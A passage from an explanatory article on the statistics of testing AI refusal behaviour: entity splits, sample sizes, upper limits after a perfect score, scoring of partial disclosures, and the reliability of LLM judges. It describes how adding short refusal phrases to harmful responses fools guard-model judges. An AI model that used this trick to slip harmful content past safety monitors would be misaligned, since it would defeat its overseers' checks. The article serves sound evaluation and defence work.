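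The correction is necessary only for conclusions about entities outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer who wants to know whether the model refuses requests about 20 particular substances can treat those 20 as the whole population, and testing more phrasings will then improve the estimate. An entity split, however, is meant to predict how the model responds to requests about substances that are not in the test.

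### How many entities does each gap need?

The phrasing gap is the easiest to measure precisely because, in a crossed design, the same entities appear in familiar and new phrasings, so most of the differences between entities cancel out. *Who Gets Named* makes a similar point about comparing models on the same prompts, where the clustering improves precision and applying the usual design effect would be a mistake.

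The entity gap compares refusal rates on two different sets of entities. If each side has 20 entities, 50 phrasings and a refusal rate near 90%, the standard error of the gap is about 6.8 points (√(4.8² + 4.8²)). A test could easily measure a gap of 10 points when the true gap is zero.

To plan a test, suppose the true refusal rates are *r*₁ for trained entities and *r*₂ for new ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly:

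entities on each side = 7.8 · [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] · [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / [*m* · (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²]

If the rates are 95% and 85%, *ρ* is 0.5 and each entity has ten phrasings, this comes to about 75 entities on each side. With one phrasing per entity, it is about 137, so using ten phrasings instead of one cuts the number of entities needed by less than half. With ten phrasings, a gap of 30 points needs only about 13 entities on each side, although the approximation is poor for such small numbers.

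Researchers who control the training can also train one copy of the model on half the entities and test it on the other half, then do the reverse with a second copy. Every entity is then familiar to one copy and new to the other, so a difference in danger or obscurity between the halves can't produce a false gap. Training several such pairs of copies would show how much of the remaining gap is due to chance in training.

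Repeating each prompt helps less than adding entities, because it only removes the randomness in the model's responses. In one of Miller's examples, where prompts vary evenly in difficulty, asking each one twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

### What does a perfect score rule out?

If a model refuses every request, the tester can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

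upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 unseen entities, this is about 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of entities gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

Each entity should count as one trial. If a model has no failures on 20 entities in 50 phrasings each, the upper limit is 14% for the share of entities it would answer in at least one of 50 phrasings. Counting all 1,000 prompts as independent would give a limit of 0.3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting the equivalent number of independent prompts (here 39) into the formula for this limit. That number comes from an approximation for variances and is not a count of trials.

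SafeMolBench's 100 harmful test prompts cover only 50 molecules, and in one input form the trained model attempted none of them. The upper limit on the share of molecules it would attempt is therefore 5.8%, whereas 100 independent prompts would give a limit of 3.0%. In the other form, the model attempted an average of 2% of the prompts. If a run had two attempts on different molecules, the upper limit would be about 12%.

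A perfect score is also less informative if the model would have failed to answer anyway. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. For SafeMolBench, this can be the chemistry model before safety training. That model attempted only half the prompts in the form where the safety-trained model had no failures, and those attempts must have involved between 25 and 50 molecules. The upper limit on the failure rate for molecules the original model would try to make is therefore between 5.8% and 11%.

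Much lower limits require more entities than most fields can supply. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to establish a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. If SafeMolBench had used all 618 of its hazardous molecules for testing and recorded no failures, the limit would still have been about 0.5%, with no hazardous molecules left for training.

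### Were the entities a fair sample?

These limits apply to other entities only if the tested ones are a random sample from the group that matters. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a perfect score sets no limit on failures there. A model with a perfect score could fail on every hazard people ask about if none of them is in the test.

The 5.8% limit applies at best to molecules like those that Wang and colleagues collected for SafeMolBench. They started with 774 hazardous molecules and removed those that had invalid structures or for which their software could not find reliable reaction information. This removed 29% of the chemical weapons and poisons but only 7% of the controlled drugs. If the missing molecules are chemically unusual, they may also be the ones a model is least likely to recognise.

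Automatic checks can also remove hazardous requests from a test. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, used a language model to check that their rewritten test prompts kept the original intent. Of the 17 chemical and biological requests that reached this check, only three made it into the final analysis. The checking model returned 105 empty verdicts on the other 14.

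A random sample can also be the wrong choice for very rare hazards. If one entity in a thousand would cause a serious failure, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. Experts can add entities they expect to be difficult, but the tester should score those separately, because the formula for the upper limit doesn't apply to the combined set.

### Which responses count as refusals?

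Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is easy, but it misses refusals that are worded differently and counts a response as safe if the model apologises and then helps. How such mixed responses are scored can change the result a lot. SynthRefusal, by Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a refusal rate of 54% on poisons, leaving out partial disclosures. Counting partial disclosures as failures would lower the rate to 31%, while counting them as refusals would raise it to 74%.

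Scorers face a similar choice when a model mistakes one substance for another. Suppose it misidentifies 15 of 50 new entities and refuses requests about 28 of the other 35. Its refusal rate is 80% if the misidentified entities are excluded, 56% if they count as failures and 86% if they count as refusals. Models are likely to misidentify obscure entities more often, so the excluded share may well differ between trained and new entities. Publishing that share for every cell lets readers check whether it could account for the gap.

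Testers also have to decide whether a model fails when it tries to help with a harmful request but gives incorrect instructions. Before safety training, ReactXT, one of the chemistry models in SafeMolBench, attempted 46% of harmful requests in one form, but a judge rated none of its procedures correct. Correct procedures matter most for estimating present danger, but attempts are a better measure of an entity gap. A model may know less about new entities and so give correct harmful instructions for them less often, even if it never refuses.

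### Can the judge be trusted?

In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues compared two language models as judges. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The judges agreed closely on whether a response was a refusal (kappa was about 0.95 for both models tested), but much less on whether it contained usable harmful content (0.47 for one model and 0.21 for the other).

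Replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe responses from 6.4% to 17.4%, but a difference between two test conditions fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. In the main experiment, the judges agreed more about harmful content, with a kappa of about 0.88 for the same two models, perhaps because there was more of it to judge. Two people then labelled a sample of 185 responses. The automatic judges matched the final human labels on 182 and 183 responses for refusal, and on 178 and 177 for unsafe content.

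Gaps may be more trustworthy than the rates themselves, but only if the judge makes the same errors in both groups. This may not hold for entity gaps, because the judge may also be worse at recognizing unfamiliar hazards. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about trained entities and 30% of those about new ones. If the judge detects 95% of the harmful answers in the first group and 60% in the second, the measured rates are 9.5% and 18%, and the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 8.5. Human experts should check responses from every cell, including some that the judge labelled safe.

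Adding more automatic judges is a poor substitute for these checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that judges from different model families tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine provides only about as much information as two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model provided as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

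Guard models used as judges can mistake refusal-like language for a safe response, even though developers build them to detect harmful content. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Refusal Looks Safe* by adding short refusal phrases to the beginning of harmful responses and leaving the harmful content unchanged. In one test, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to safe for 16.4% of the harmful responses, averaged over seven guards.

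The likely cause is another shortcut in training data. In one dataset used to train guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". A guard could therefore learn to recognise refusals instead of checking whether a response contained anything dangerous. The guard trained on that dataset changed its verdict on 37.7% of harmful responses when the researchers added refusal sentences, compared with 0.7% when they added other sentences. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses changed their verdicts on only about 5% when refusals were added.

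Feng and colleagues reduced the average from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a small set of internal components, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Without such a fix, it is risky to use a guard to score partial disclosures, which contain both a refusal and useful information. If the guard accepts custom rules, a tester can check it beforehand with harmless material, for example by adding a rule against recipes and submitting a recipe that begins with a refusal to give one.

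### The average and the worst entity

A refusal rate of 98% across 50 entities could mean that a model refuses 98% of requests about each entity, or that it refuses every request about 49 of them and answers every request about the last. In the second case, anyone interested in that hazard can get help every time.

The average failure rate is a reasonable summary when failures do similar amounts of harm and a single failure is tolerable, as with mild insults or minor spam. It is misleading when one entity is far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests about 49 minor hazards and 30% of requests about one severe hazard. Its average failure rate is 1.6%. If people ask about all 50 equally often and a failure on the severe hazard does 1,000 times as much damage as a failure on a minor one, the severe hazard accounts for more than 99% of the expected harm.

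The worst case can also be well above the average for phrasings. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the guard with the highest failure rate changed its verdict in 26% of cases when they averaged over the three phrases, but in 38% when they counted every response for which at least one phrase succeeded.

The lowest refusal rate in a test tends to exaggerate how poorly the model does on that entity. If a model refuses 95% of requests about each of 50 entities, and the tester makes 20 independent requests about each, there is a 98% chance that at least one entity will have a measured refusal rate of 85% or lower, and a 55% chance that at least one will have a rate of 80% or lower. These low rates would arise by chance, since the model treats all the entities alike. The tester should therefore retest the entities with the lowest rates using new prompts, and use only the second set of results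 to estimate how often the model fails on them.
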